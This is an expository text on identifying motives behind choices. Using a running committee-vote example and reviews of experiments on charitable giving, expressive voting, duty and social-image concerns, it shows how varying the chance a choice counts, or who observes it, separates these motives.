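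The theorem covers many motives, including selfishness, altruism, envy and a preference for equal shares. The person may even care what others think of her, provided that they learn of her choice only if it takes effect. In Ana's model, this condition would move social image, $m$, inside the bracket, making the log-odds $p(D + m) + e$. If others learned how she voted in any case, $m$ would stay outside with $e$, and changing $p$ couldn't separate the two. An experimenter who wants to isolate act value therefore has to hide or destroy the choices that don't take effect.

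### Duty, and mixtures of duty and results

Someone who acts purely from duty doesn't respond to $p$ either. Chen and Schonger represent such a person as ranking options first by how well they fulfil her duty, and using consequences only to break ties. If she thinks she must give at least 5 francs, and would otherwise like to keep her money, she gives 5 francs whether the gift has a 1 per cent or a 100 per cent chance of going through. She wouldn't breach her duty for any saving, however large or likely.

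Behaviour changes only when a person trades the two off. In their 2013 draft, Chen and Schonger give an example in which a donor has one ideal gift $d_c$ as far as the consequences go and another, $d_d$, as far as duty goes, and dislikes departing from either. If the weight on duty is $\mu$ and the dislike grows with the square of the distance, her best gift is

$$d^* = \frac{p(1-\mu)\,d_c + \mu\, d_d}{p(1-\mu) + \mu}$$

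which is an average of the two ideals. Suppose that she'd like to keep everything, thinks she ought to give half, and weighs the two equally. She gives 25 per cent of her money if the gift is certain to go through and about 45 per cent if the chance is one in ten. As $p$ falls, the gift approaches what duty recommends, so the direction of the change shows on which side of her other wishes her duty lies. It need not be the generous side. A parent who wants to impress a charity's staff but feels obliged to save for her children would give *less* as $p$ fell.

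So only a change in behaviour is informative. A person whose behaviour never changes may care only about results or only about duty. She may also care about both when the same gift is best for each, in which case $d_c = d_d$ and the formula gives that gift at every $p$. And when there are just two options, one motive may outweigh the other at every $p$. If Ana chose without noise and her act value were 3, she would always vote yes, because her act value would exceed even a certain loss of 2.

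### Noise and the 50 per cent line

The theorem is about people who never choose a dominated option. Anyone who follows the logit rule sometimes chooses one, so the simplest version of the test doesn't work for them.

Ben, who also sits on the committee, has the same $D = -2$ as Ana but no expressive aim. When he decides alone, he votes yes 12 per cent of the time. When his vote decides one time in ten, his log-odds are −0.2 and he votes yes 45 per cent of the time. At one in a hundred, it is nearly 50 per cent. His errors matter less as less depends on his choice, so he makes more of them. An observer who knew the theorem but forgot about noise would see Ben's support for the charity almost quadruple and conclude that he has a strong sense of duty.

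But Ben's rate never crosses 50 per cent, because his log-odds are $pD$, which has the same sign at every $p$. Ana's rate does cross it, going from 27 per cent to 69, and noise alone can't produce that. The crossing is good evidence even if the observer doesn't know how noisy people are or whether they become more careless as the stakes fall, because more noise only brings a rate closer to 50 per cent. This assumes that errors favour neither option. If the yes button is easier to reach, a careless Ben might cross 50 per cent too.

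The crossing test misses many people with expressive aims. Someone with $D = 2$ and $e = 1$ is above 50 per cent at every $p$, because both aims favour the same vote. The observer has to rely on the rate she approaches as $p$ goes to zero, which is 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for someone with no expressive aim. Estimating that rate requires either observations at very low $p$ or assuming the straight line holds there.

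### Donations in sealed envelopes

Chen and Schonger tested their theorem in Zurich with participants aged 18 to 30. Each participant had 20 Swiss francs (10 in one classroom session) and wrote down how much of it to give to Doctors Without Borders, on paper that went into a sealed envelope. A wheel with 16 numbers then determined whether the experimenters would open the envelope and carry out the decision or shred the envelope unopened. Participants had seen the shredder at work beforehand and had looked into its bin. They knew the chance that their decision would be carried out, which was either 15 in 16 or 3 in 16.

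In most experiments, a participant might choose partly to look generous to the researchers or to give them useful data. Here, shredding meant that she could do neither unless her decision took effect. Each participant also saw only one value of $p$, so nobody could compare two versions of the question and guess that the experimenters expected different answers.

The experimenters varied what happened to the money when they shredded an envelope. For some participants the charity then got nothing, and for others it got the whole sum. The average donations, as shares of the endowment, were:

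| If the envelope is shredded | Chance of taking effect 15/16 | Chance of taking effect 3/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity gets nothing | 28% | 40% |
| Charity gets everything | 20% | 34% |

Overall, donations rose from 25 per cent when the choice had a high chance of affecting the outcome to 38 per cent when it had a low chance. One would expect a rise if people feel they ought to give more than they want to.

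The two rows help to rule out one way of caring about results that violates stochastic dominance. The economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children who would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them. She cares about the fairness of the lottery as well as who gets the treat. A participant might similarly want the charity to receive, say, 30 per cent *on average*. If the charity gets nothing from shredded envelopes, the participant has to write a larger number when her envelope is less likely to count. If the charity gets everything from shredded envelopes, it already receives 81 per cent on average at the low chance, so she should write zero. Donations rose in both rows, so this can't be the main explanation.

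The sample is the weak point, because the researchers could analyse only the 71 of 264 participants whose envelopes the wheel spared. The effect in their regression is significant only at the 10 per cent level, although a comparison of medians gives a p-value of 0.04. The 2013 draft reported a larger effect, with donations rising from 20 to 36 per cent, and described donations across its two experiments as "50-85% more generous" at low probabilities. In the published article, the increase in the laboratory is about 50 per cent. The draft also attributed 40 to 58 per cent of moral decision-making to duty, a figure the article doesn't repeat.

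### The same test online

To get a larger sample and test much lower chances, Chen and Schonger recruited 902 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. The workers first transcribed three paragraphs, so that few would drop out once they saw the real question. Each worker then divided a 50-cent bonus between themselves and the Red Cross, with a 100, 66, 33, 5 or 1 per cent chance that the division would take effect. Average donations rose steadily as the chance fell, from 18 per cent of the bonus when the division was certain to take effect to 27 per cent when the chance was 1 per cent. These figures are the same in the draft and the article.

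The effect is significant at the 5 per cent level, but only at the 10 per cent level once the regression includes the workers' age, religion and other characteristics. It is also small compared with the differences between people. The chance that a choice takes effect accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in donations, and according to the draft, many workers seem to give nothing, half or everything whatever the chance.

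This version has no shredder, so the researchers could see every decision, and a wish to look good to them would count as part of the expressive aim. The instructions in the draft also told workers that the program might choose a different amount because the payment software was "still rough", so some workers may not have taken the stated chances literally.

Noise could explain the increase in both experiments only if many participants were careless at low $p$. Someone who picks an amount at random gives half on average, so carelessness would raise donations too, and neither experiment's average rose above 50 per cent. But if everyone chose carefully at the higher chance, about half the Zurich participants with the lower chance would have had to pick at random to produce the rise from 25 to 38 per cent. By the same calculation, more than a quarter of the online workers with a 1 per cent chance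 would have had to do so. The plain logit rule predicts too large an increase online. A group of selfish workers noisy enough to give 18 per cent when the decision counted would choose almost at random at $p = 0.01$ and give close to 50 per cent, not 27.

Chen and Schonger consider a related explanation, that people with little at stake don't bother to think and fall back on a habit such as splitting evenly. They found that participants in Zurich spent roughly the same time deciding at both chances, and those who took longer gave no less. The draft reported shorter times at the low chance, but time didn't predict donations in that version either. So some of the increase may be noise or habit, but probably not most of it.

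The online result also fits poorly with the simple theory of expressive choice. At a 1 per cent chance, giving away the whole bonus costs half a cent on average. If giving more always felt better, nearly everyone should have given everything, but the workers kept almost three quarters. Chen and Schonger explain this by arguing that duty requires only a limited gift. They fit a straight line to the donations and interpret its value at $p = 0$, about 25 per cent, as the gift people would make from duty alone. That figure is doubtful as a description of any individual, because the average includes both altruists who care only about results and selfish people who give nothing, and neither group's giving changes with $p$.

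Chen and Schonger also replaced simple self-interest in the model with a standard theory in which people dislike unequal shares. For the usual range of that theory's parameters, the data didn't fit any version of the model in which consequences had some weight. They take this as a sign that the workers acted largely out of duty. It could just as easily be a sign that they gave duty and the dislike of inequality the wrong mathematical form.

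If the effect is real, it is a problem for a common way of collecting preference data. Experimenters often ask people to make many decisions and carry out just one, chosen by lottery. This saves money and is harmless when someone is choosing between two gambles for herself. But it gives each decision a small $p$, so, as Chen and Schonger point out, people will appear more generous than they would if the decision were certain to count. Raising the stakes wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. Surveys about hypothetical policies are an extreme case.

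Outside the laboratory, $p$ rarely varies at random. Chen and Schonger cite work by Bergstrom, Garratt and Sheehan-Connor on Americans who register as bone marrow donors. Registrants are asked to undergo surgery only if a patient needs a match, and the chance of being asked differs between ethnic groups. Groups whose members were more likely to be asked were less likely to sign up. That fits a mixture of motives, since people risk little by registering when they are unlikely to be asked. But the groups differ in many other ways, and people can back out after registering, so the pattern would be weak evidence without the experiments.

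### Experiments on voting

Brennan and Lomasky's theory is about elections, and several experimenters have tested it with small ones. Their results disagree.

Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral bias in large elections*, had people vote for either an option that served their own material interest or one they could regard as more ethical. The ethical option did better as the chance of being pivotal fell. The theory predicts this because people who vote have less reason to vote selfishly, and people with only a selfish reason to vote are more likely to stay home. Small and large elections therefore have different voters, and an observer who sees only the ballots can't separate the two effects.

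In *Non-consequentialist voting* (2012), Shayo and Harel changed the chance of being pivotal while keeping everything else the same. Votes changed significantly, and the size of the change implied that at least 12.5 per cent of participants cared how they voted, apart from any effect on the result. This figure is a lower bound because people with expressive aims needn't switch their votes, but it is far from showing that everyone votes expressively.

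Two other experiments went against the theory. Jean-Robert Tyran (2004), in *Voting when money and morals conflict*, let participants vote on a proposal to take money from all of them and donate it to charity. He didn't find that people became more willing to vote for the donation as their votes became less likely to matter. Participants tended to vote for it if they expected others to. They may have wanted to conform, or generous people may expect others to be generous too.

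Kamenica and Egan Brad (2014), in *Voters, dictators, and peons*, asked whether expressive voting could explain why poor people vote against redistribution. If the chance of being pivotal, $p$, multiplies only the outcome gain, a voter's financial interest should influence her vote less as $p$ falls. They found that it had the same influence at every $p$.

That result is a problem for the logit rule as well as the expressive theory. Ben has no expressive aim, but under the logit rule money should still affect his votes less as $p$ falls, because $p$ multiplies $D$ for him too. The participants behaved more like the people in Chen and Schonger's theorem, who choose the same way at every $p$. Perhaps they voted as if their votes would decide the outcome, without thinking about the odds. If many people do this, a learner that divides by $p$ to recover $D$ will greatly exaggerate how much they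 want their side to win.

A newer experiment, in a setting very close to Ana's, also supports the theory. Ginzburg, Guerra and Lekfuangfu (2022), in *Counting on my vote not counting*, studied committees voting on a charitable donation that would cost every member money if it passed. They made each vote less likely to be decisive by enlarging the committee or requiring more votes for approval. The share of votes in favour went up, in line with their model.

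They then estimated how altruistic and expressive preferences were distributed among the participants. In Ana's terms, altruism affects $D$ and the expressive preference is $e$. Nobody told the participants what $p$ was, because it depended on how the others voted. A member who expects the rest to vote no under a demanding rule will think she can vote expressively without changing the outcome, and a member who thinks further may realise that the others are reasoning the same way. They therefore also estimated how many steps ahead each person thinks. This is more realistic than assuming everyone knew the correct $p$, but it makes the estimates of $e$ depend on a theory of what people believe about each other.

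Reviewers call the evidence on expressive voting mixed, and the results may differ for several reasons. The experimenters offered different moral causes, and a participant who sees nothing admirable in a proposal places no act value on voting for it. They also varied $p$ in different ways, some of which left participants to guess its value. Chen and Schonger note that when the count is public, even a vote that doesn't change the result can add to the winner's legitimacy.

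The experiments that found an effect are still hard to explain if nobody has expressive aims. The experiments that found no effect mean these aims are probably weaker or less widespread than in Caplan's example of the unanimous war. A learner that assumed $e = 0$ for everyone would be wrong about some people, but fewer than if it assumed every voter resembles Ana.

### Why turnout is a poor test

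The value of $p$ varies hugely between elections, and Brennan and Lomasky suggested using turnout to test whether people vote for the sake of the result. A vote is far more likely to be decisive in a close race than in a landslide, so if people voted for the result, many more of them should vote in close races. By this reasoning, if turnout barely responds to how close the race is, people must be voting for some other reason.

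The economists J. R. Clark and Dwight Lee object that a large ratio between two tiny probabilities doesn't matter to a voter. Suppose a vote is worth a tenth of a cent to someone, and the race tightens so that her vote is a hundred times more likely to be decisive. Her vote is now worth ten cents, and she still has no instrumental reason to walk to the polling station. If she stays home in both cases, or votes in both, we therefore learn nothing about how she would act if her vote mattered.

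This is a more severe form of the problem with Ana at $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.2$. The precision of the estimate depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio, and that difference is close to zero for any two national elections. Turnout tends to be somewhat higher in close races, but close races also bring more campaigning and more interesting news, which could also raise turnout.

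### Varying what others give

To test for Andreoni's warm glow in gifts to charity, economists often leave $p$ at 1 and instead change how much other people give.

Suppose Carla gives $20 to a charity that has $10 from other donors. The government then taxes her $6 and gives it to the same charity. If she cares only about how much the charity has and how much she has left, she will cut her gift to $14. This restores the outcome she preferred before the tax, with $30 for the charity and the same amount for herself. Crowding out is complete, because her gift falls by the full amount of the tax. If she also enjoys giving, she will cut her gift by less than $6, because paying the tax doesn't give her that enjoyment. Incomplete crowding out is therefore a sign that she gets this enjoyment, called *warm glow*, from giving.

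Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) point out in *Why Do People Give?* that earlier experiments measured crowding out at only one level of giving by others. For a donor motivated by both altruism and warm glow, crowding out depends on that level. When the charity has very little, she gives mainly out of concern for its clients and behaves almost like a pure altruist. When others have given a great deal, another dollar does less good, so warm glow makes up more of her reason to give and crowding out is weaker. An experiment that measured crowding out only where the charity was poor could therefore miss the warm glow altogether, and no single measurement could determine how strong each motive was.

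Their own experiment measured crowding out when others gave little and when others gave a lot. Crowding out fell as others gave more, so warm glow was present. But the warm glow was weak, and altruism accounted for most of the giving.

This is compatible with Chen and Schonger's finding that donors respond to $p$, because the two methods pick out different motives. Carla's glow may depend on her money reaching the charity. In that case, a decision that ends up in the shredder gives her nothing, so everything she gets from the gift, including the glow, is proportional to $p$, and she writes down the same amount at every $p$. Chen and Schonger show in their draft that a donor with Andreoni's preferences does this. Their test would classify her as caring only about consequences, even though she would fail the crowding-out test for pure altruism.

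A donor with pure act value is harder to identify by changing what others give. If she thinks she ought to give $20 whatever happens to it, she'll give $20 both before and after the tax, and crowding out will be zero. Crowding out will also be zero for a donor who enjoys the glow of a delivered $20 and has a fixed idea of how large a decent gift is. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change both what others give and the chance that the gift goes through.

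## Varying who sees the choice and how it is asked for

Ana has been voting by secret ballot, so the observer could leave social image out of his equations. To measure it, he can keep the outcome the same and change who sees her vote.

### Opening the ballot

Suppose Ana decides alone, so $p = 1$. In secret she votes yes 27 per cent of the time. When she has to raise her hand in front of her colleagues, she votes yes 45 per cent of the time. Her log-odds have risen from −1 to −0.2, and if nothing else has changed, the difference is the contribution of social image:

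$$m = -0.2 - (-1) = 0.8$$

With 100 votes under each ballot, the standard error on $m$ is about 0.3, so the observer can be fairly confident that she cares what her colleagues think.

He has learned nothing new about where she wants the money to go, because subtracting one log-odds from the other cancels both $D$ and $e$. He still knows only that they add up to −1. Another member might like the charity to have the money ($D = 1$) but think it wrong for a committee to give away other people's funds ($e = -2$). She would vote the same way as Ana under both ballots. To tell the two members apart, the observer also has to vary $p$.

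If he varies both, he can check whether the influence of image depends on the vote taking effect. Suppose Ana's vote decides the outcome one time in ten. If her colleagues always see her vote, the model predicts that she votes yes 83 per cent of the time. If they see it only when it decides the outcome, image counts for a tenth as much and the prediction is 71 per cent.

A secret ballot doesn't remove self-image from the observer's estimate of $e$, because Ana still knows how she voted. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, review research on how people protect their view of themselves, for example by avoiding information or decisions and by remembering selectively. Opening the ballot may make a yes do less for Ana's opinion of herself. A yes in front of colleagues is weaker evidence of generosity, even to her, because she may have wanted their approval. If so, the 0.8 is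 a gain in social image minus a loss in self-image.

People also differ in how much an audience affects them. Henry and Sonntag, in *Measuring Image Concerns*, designed a game to measure this for each person. A third of their participants seemed not to care at all how others saw them, and another third cared a lot. So if a committee's yes votes rise from 27 to 45 per cent when voting becomes public, some members may have changed completely and others not at all. An audience doesn't always have an effect. Galbiati, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *How (not) to elicit social image effects*, report a case where disclosure did not increase people's effort for charity.

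### Honour and stigma

$m$ can vary even for a single person. Ana's colleagues judge her by what her vote reveals, and that depends on how everyone else votes.

Suppose half the people who might sit on such a committee are generous and half aren't, and that the colleagues know how often each kind votes yes. Bayes' rule then determines what they should conclude from a single vote:

| Generous people voting yes | Others voting yes | Chance that a yes voter is generous | Chance that a no voter is generous |
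|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

In the second row almost everyone votes yes, so a yes does very little for Ana's reputation but a no would badly damage it. Few people vote yes in the third row, which makes a no easy to excuse and a yes greatly to her credit. *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2026) analyses this kind of stigma and honour, along with social norms. The gap between the two reputations is 43 percentage points in both rows. If Ana cares about her reputation in proportion to that chance, she has the same incentive to vote yes in both committees, although she would much rather be asked in the third row's committee, where she can only gain by standing out. In the first row the gap is 63 points, so her incentive is about 50% larger.

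The observer therefore can't apply the 0.8 to another committee. He can't even rely on it in the same committee if the rules change, because a rule that changes how everybody votes also changes what he can infer from each vote.

### A model of giving in front of others

Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns*, model both sides of this together. People choose with an eye to what observers will infer, and observers draw their inferences knowing that people do so. A person can do good ($a = 1$) or not ($a = 0$), and her utility is

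$$(ve - c)\,a + \mu\,\hat{v}(a)$$

In this formula, $e$ is the size of the benefit to others, though in Ana's equations the same letter stands for act value. She cares about the benefit by an amount $v$, and providing it has a cost to her of $c$. The last term is her image, where $\hat{v}(a)$ is how much observers expect her to care, given what she did, and $\mu$ is how much that matters to her. In Ana's terms, $ve - c$ is the outcome gain $D$, and $m$ is $\mu[\hat{v}(1) - \hat{v}(0)]$. The model has no act value, so the people in it care only about consequences and image.

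The observer can also be the person herself. When she chooses, she has a sense of how much she cares, but later she remembers only what she did and has to judge herself by that.

A small example shows how the model works. Half the people are generous and would give up €100 to provide the benefit. The other half are selfish and wouldn't give up anything. Set $e$ to 1, so that $v$ is 100 or 0, and set $\mu$ to 0.2, so that being taken for generous instead of selfish is worth €20. An experimenter asks everyone whether they will provide the benefit at a cost of $c$, and observers see the answers:

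| Cost | Who gives | Value of giving to one's image |
|---|---|---|
| Under €10 | Everyone | €10 |
| €10 to €20 | The generous and some of the selfish | Rises from €10 to €20 |
| €20 to €110 | Only the generous | €20 |
| Over €110 | Nobody | €10 |

When giving costs less than €10, everyone *pools* on giving. Observers therefore learn nothing from a gift and assume the giver is average, with an expected $v$ of 50. They would assume anyone who refused was selfish, with a $v$ of 0. The difference of 50, multiplied by $\mu$, is worth €10, so selfish people are willing to pay up to €10 to give, even though they don't value the gift itself.

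Between €20 and €110, the two groups *separate*: the generous give and the selfish refuse. A gift now proves that the giver is generous, which is worth €20, so the selfish won't pay more than that for it. Above €110, everyone pools on refusing. Someone who refuses is then thought average, so a surprise gift would raise her expected $v$ only from 50 to 100, which is worth €10. The generous will therefore pay at most €110, of which €100 is for the benefit and €10 for their image.

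As the cost rises, the value of giving for a person's image thus doubles and then halves, while $\mu$ and everyone's preferences stay the same. Between €110 and €120, the model allows two outcomes. In one, observers expect the generous to give, so anyone who refuses looks selfish, and the generous pay the extra to avoid that. In the other, observers expect nobody to give, and nobody does. Bénabou and colleagues assume that people settle on whichever outcome is better for both groups, which here is the one where nobody gives. Real communities might not settle on the better outcome, so two towns with identical preferences could behave differently.

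An observer who ignored people's concern for their image would overestimate how much both groups care. At a cost of €105, he would see half the population pay, even though the benefit is worth less than that to them. At €5, he would see everyone pay and conclude that the selfish care a little.

### Direct questions and price lists

Many experimenters use a *price list* instead of a single question. The participant says at each of a series of prices whether she would provide the benefit or take the money, and a random draw then selects the price that counts. If image doesn't matter, she has no reason to lie and should choose the benefit at every price below what it's worth to her. The list therefore reveals her valuation, while a single question reveals only whether it's above or below one price.

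When people care about image, the list distorts their answers differently. Suppose prices run from €0 to €200, all equally likely. A selfish person who claims she'd give up as much as $c$ has a $c/200$ chance of having to pay, and pays $c/2$ on average when she does, so the claim costs her $c^2/400$ in expectation.

If $\mu$ is 0.2 as before, she would have to claim €100 to pass for generous. That would cost her €25 on average for an improvement in her image worth only €20, so she admits that the benefit is worth nothing to her. The generous person can also tell the truth, since nobody is imitating her. Both answers are therefore accurate, whereas everyone would have given if asked directly at €5. A €5 gift is enough to look generous in answer to the direct question, but on a list the selfish would have to match the full amount that a generous person names. Bénabou and colleagues call this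 the *discouragement effect*.

When image matters much more, with $\mu$ at 2.4, everyone refuses every price on the list. Refusing them all costs a selfish person €100 on average, which is the average price. Since everyone else refuses too, it also makes her look average instead of selfish, which is worth €120 to her. If she were asked directly about €150, refusing would cost her the full €150, and in equilibrium only 60 per cent of selfish people refuse. This difference reflects the *cheap-act effect*, in which a person can name a very high price and usually pay a lower one. A second effect, the *cheap-talk effect*, matters most when image concerns are moderate. A person who names a price below the top of the list might not have to pay anything, because the price drawn may be higher.

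Neither method is always more accurate. When $\mu$ is 0.5, the list is better for learning about the selfish, who still answer it truthfully, but worse for learning about the generous. The generous have to claim €141 to deter the selfish from imitating them, whereas they would pay only €125 in answer to a direct question.

In the example where everyone refuses every price, half the people don't care about the benefit at all. The refusals can still be mistaken for moral duty, because everyone looks as though no amount of money could make them do wrong. Bénabou and colleagues call such behaviour "observationally deontological".

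### An experiment on saving a life

Bénabou and colleagues tested the model at the University of Bonn with 697 participants. Each could take money or have the researchers donate €350 to an Indian charity that treats tuberculosis. The researchers calculated that the donation would pay for treating five patients, one of whom would otherwise be expected to die.

Some participants faced a direct choice between the donation and €100. Others filled in a list with prices from €0 to €200 in steps of €10. In the low-image sessions, a randomly chosen participant handed out the payments in sealed envelopes, so not even the experimenters could connect a choice with a name. In the high-image sessions, participants knew that they would have to read their choices aloud to a committee of three, which would rate how prosocial they were. These were the shares who chose the donation over €100:

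| | Direct question | Price list |
|---|---|---|
| Low image | 59% | 48% |
| High image | 63% | 72% |

The direct question produced more donations with low image and the list produced more with high image, as the model predicts, but each of these differences is significant only at the 6 to 7 per cent level. The evidence is stronger that the committee mattered more for people filling in the list than for people answering the direct question, on whom it had no detectable effect. That difference is significant at the 1 per cent level.

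Applying Ana's method to these figures shows how misleading a single estimate of $m$ could be. The log-odds of donating rise by about 0.16 with the direct question and by about 1.0 with the list, so image looks about six times as important with the list, even though the participants came from the same pool and faced the same committee.

To test whether lists simply confuse people or push them towards the middle, Bénabou and colleagues repeated the comparison with 366 new participants and a €35 voucher for the university's shop, since choosing a voucher doesn't make anyone look virtuous. When asked directly, 25 per cent chose the voucher over €10, compared with 30 per cent on a list, and the difference isn't significant. This makes confusion a less likely explanation, though the stakes were a tenth as large and people took part from home because of the pandemic.

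The main experiment probably made image more important than it would be outside the laboratory, because the committee heard everyone's choices but the researchers carried out those of only one pair per session, or roughly one participant in ten. Bénabou and colleagues note that in their model this is equivalent to dividing $\mu$ by the chance that a choice takes effect. This was true for both ways of asking, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

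On the low-image list, 26 per cent of participants still chose the donation over €200, the highest price. Bénabou and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the share who would refuse at any price, since some would presumably give in at €1,000 and others may have been protecting their self-image. With the committee present, 44 per cent chose the donation over €200, so a good part of what looked like unconditional principle depended on the audience. The study is still a working paper, which co-author Henkel lists as under revision for *Games and Economic Behavior*.

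### Putting a price on image

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) uses door-to-door fundraising around Chicago to test whether people give because they like giving or because they dislike refusing. Fundraisers visited 7,668 households. Some households got no warning, some found a flyer on the doorknob a day earlier with the hour of the visit, and some got a flyer with a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

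People who are warned of a visit should try to be at home if they like giving, and to be out if they give only because refusing is unpleasant. On average, the warnings led people to avoid the visit. About 41 per cent of households opened the door without a warning, and this share fell by 9 per cent with the plain flyer and by 23 per cent with the flyer that had an opt-out box. The plain flyer didn't reduce the share who gave, perhaps because keen donors stayed in while reluctant ones left. The opt-out box reduced giving by 28 per cent for a local children's hospital and by 40 per cent for a little-known charity in another state. Nearly all the lost gifts were of $10 or less.

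To convert this avoidance into dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues needed to know how much people would change their plans for money, so they ran a parallel experiment in which surveyors offered up to $10 for answering some questions, again with and without flyers. By comparing the two experiments, they estimated that refusing the fundraiser was as bad for a person as losing about $3.80 when the request was for the hospital and $1.40 when it was for the other charity. They also estimated that half the donors would rather have avoided the visit.

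A learner that took each small gift as evidence of a wish to fund the hospital would therefore often be wrong. But the $3.80 may not all reflect concern for social image. Ticking the box also shows the fundraiser, and possibly the neighbours, that a household doesn't want to give, yet 12 per cent of households that could tick it did so. DellaVigna and colleagues think this fits a simple dislike of saying no in person better than a concern for reputation. Their design also doesn't separate concern for the hospital's patients from warm glow, since both are reasons to answer the door. And people who give small sums at the door may have quite different motives for their larger donations.

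With Gautam Rao, the same economists then applied the method to elections. A voter might vote partly so that she can truthfully say she did, like Ana when she wants to mention her vote at dinner. DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2016), in *Voting to Tell Others*, write $s_V$ for the value of being taken for a voter and $s_N$ for the value of being taken for a non-voter. If lying costs $\ell$, then each time someone asks, having voted is worth

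$$\max(s_V,\ s_N - \ell) - \max(s_N,\ s_V - \ell)$$

The first term is the highest utility a voter can get when asked whether they voted, and the second is the highest a non-voter can get. If $s_V$ is well above $s_N$, non-voters lie and the expression reduces to $\ell$, the disutility of lying, which they would have avoided by voting. The expression would be zero if people didn't mind lying or if nobody cared who voted.

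The researchers knew from public records who had voted in the 2010 congressional election. In 2011 they sent surveyors to 13,197 households where either every registered member had voted or none had. When the flyer mentioned that the survey would be about voting, non-voters opened the door 20 per cent less often. Voters didn't become keener to answer, so people seem to have been avoiding shame more than seeking pride. Voters' lack of enthusiasm may have been particular to this election, which went badly for Democrats in a largely Democratic area. Households registered as Republican did answer the door more often.

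To address the possibility that non-voters simply dislike talking about politics, the surveyors offered some respondents a survey eight minutes shorter, or an extra $5, if they said they hadn't voted. Without the offer, about half the non-voters claimed to have voted. The offer reduced that share by 12 percentage points but raised the share of voters who lied by only 2 points, a statistically insignificant increase. A dislike of talking about politics wouldn't explain why the two groups responded so differently.

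DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that people would pay about $7 on average to be seen as a voter rather than a non-voter, and about $7 to avoid lying about it. Respondents recalled being asked about five times whether they had voted, so having voted was worth about $15 in total. The total is less than five times $7 because many people would pay less than $7 to look like a voter, and those who would pay more can always lie. Without such questions, turnout would be about 2 percentage points lower, from a base of 60 per cent.

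Like the duty to vote, this $15 is the same whichever candidate she votes for, so it cancels out when an observer compares candidates. It would matter for inferring her preferences if friends also asked *whom* she voted for.

Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues measured image more directly in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (2022), where people bid to make their choices visible. Bénabou and colleagues report that the study produced evidence that the losses from shame exceed the gains from pride. In their own model, the two cancel exactly. In the committee where 90 per cent of the generous and 30 per cent of the others vote yes, for example, the 60 per cent of members who vote yes each gain 25 points of reputation and the 40 per cent who vote no each lose 37.5, so the average doesn't change. Either way, adding up what people will publicly pay for a cause overstates its value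 to them, because the total includes the image that contributors gain but not the image that the others lose.

### Paying to avoid the choice

The households that ticked the box were deciding whether to face a choice. In 2006 Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes found a simple version of this in the laboratory. They gave people $10 to share with a stranger as they wished, then offered to let them leave with $9 instead, in which case the stranger would never learn there had been anything to share. A substantial minority took the $9.

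Someone who cared only about the money wouldn't pay to leave, since she could have kept all $10. Someone who cared about the stranger wouldn't either, since she could have kept $9 and given away $1. The people who left seem to have wanted to keep the money without anyone thinking badly of them. When the stranger wouldn't have learned where any gift came from, hardly anyone paid to leave. So most of them were probably worried about what the stranger would think of them, not what they would think of themselves.

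Avoidance can also show whether Ana's act value of 1 is a satisfaction in voting yes or a discomfort in voting no. No number of votes could show this, because the logit rule uses only the difference between options. Suppose she can skip the meeting, and the committee will keep the money if she does, as she'd prefer. If voting yes is satisfying, she loses nothing by going, because she can vote no and be as well off as if she had stayed home. If voting no is uncomfortable, even her best option at the meeting leaves her 1 unit worse off than staying home, so she would give up something to stay away.

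Economists call the set of options a person will later choose from a *menu*. In standard theory, adding options never makes a menu worse, because the person can ignore them. In *Ashamed to Be Selfish* (2012), David Dillenberger and Philipp Sadowski studied a person who sometimes prefers a smaller menu. She picks a menu in private, then later chooses from it while the other person affected by her choice watches. They showed that if her choices between menus meet certain consistency conditions, an observer can use those choices to infer how she ranks the options selfishly, which option she thinks is right, and how much shame she feels for falling short of it.

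Suppose a man can choose between two menus. The first has one option, keeping €10, and the second lets him either keep the €10 or split it evenly with a stranger. If he likes sharing, he takes the second. If he takes the first, he dislikes having the chance to share, and the observer can find out how much by lowering the €10 in the first menu until he is indifferent between the two. If he is indifferent at €7, he would keep the €10 in front of the stranger, and the shame of doing so would be as bad for him as losing €3. If he is indifferent at €5, the shame would be at least as bad as losing €5, which is enough to make him split. Someone who watched him split would think him generous, but his choice of menu shows that he would rather not have had the opportunity.

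This works only if his choice of menu doesn't affect his image. If the stranger could see him turn down the chance to share, shame might also lead him to choose the larger menu. The effect on his self-image is harder to remove, because he knows what he is avoiding.

People can avoid a choice for other reasons too. Someone might cross the road to avoid a fundraiser because she's in a hurry, or because she knows she'd feel sorry for the patients and give more than she can afford. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* tests a related case, in which people decline to find out whether a choice that benefits them will hurt someone else. Researchers had often explained this as a way to have an excuse for being selfish. The study, which had 6,421 participants, compared the usual set-up with versions that removed image concerns and changed as little else as possible. Image concerns accounted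 for some of the avoidance, but much less than one might have expected.

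## When observed choices cannot separate the two aims

An observer can learn a good deal about Ana's motives by varying $p$ or changing who sees the vote. Most observers can do neither, and have only records of what people did under the conditions at the time. If $p$ never changed, they cannot learn what Ana wants done with the money, however many more votes they observe.

### Ana and Felix

Felix sits on a committee like Ana's, and his vote also decides the outcome one time in ten. He badly wants the charity to have the money ($D = 8$) and places no value on the act of voting for it ($e = 0$). His log-odds of voting yes are $0.1 \times 8 = 0.8$, and Ana's are $0.1 \times (-2) + 1 = 0.8$, so each votes yes 69 per cent of the time. If they decided alone, Ana would vote yes 27 per cent of the time and Felix more than 99.9 per cent.

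An observer can turn Ana into Felix by adding 10 to her outcome gain and taking 1 off her act value. The same trade works for any number $k$, because

$$p(D + k) + (e - pk) = pD + e$$

With $k = -10$, a member would lose 12 if the donation passed but gain 2 from voting for it. She too votes yes 69 per cent of the time, but if she decided alone, she would vote yes less than once in 20,000 votes.

More data will make the observer more certain that the log-odds are 0.8. But every pair of values on this line gives each vote the same probability, so if he starts out thinking that a new member is as likely to resemble Ana as Felix, he'll still think so however many votes he sees.

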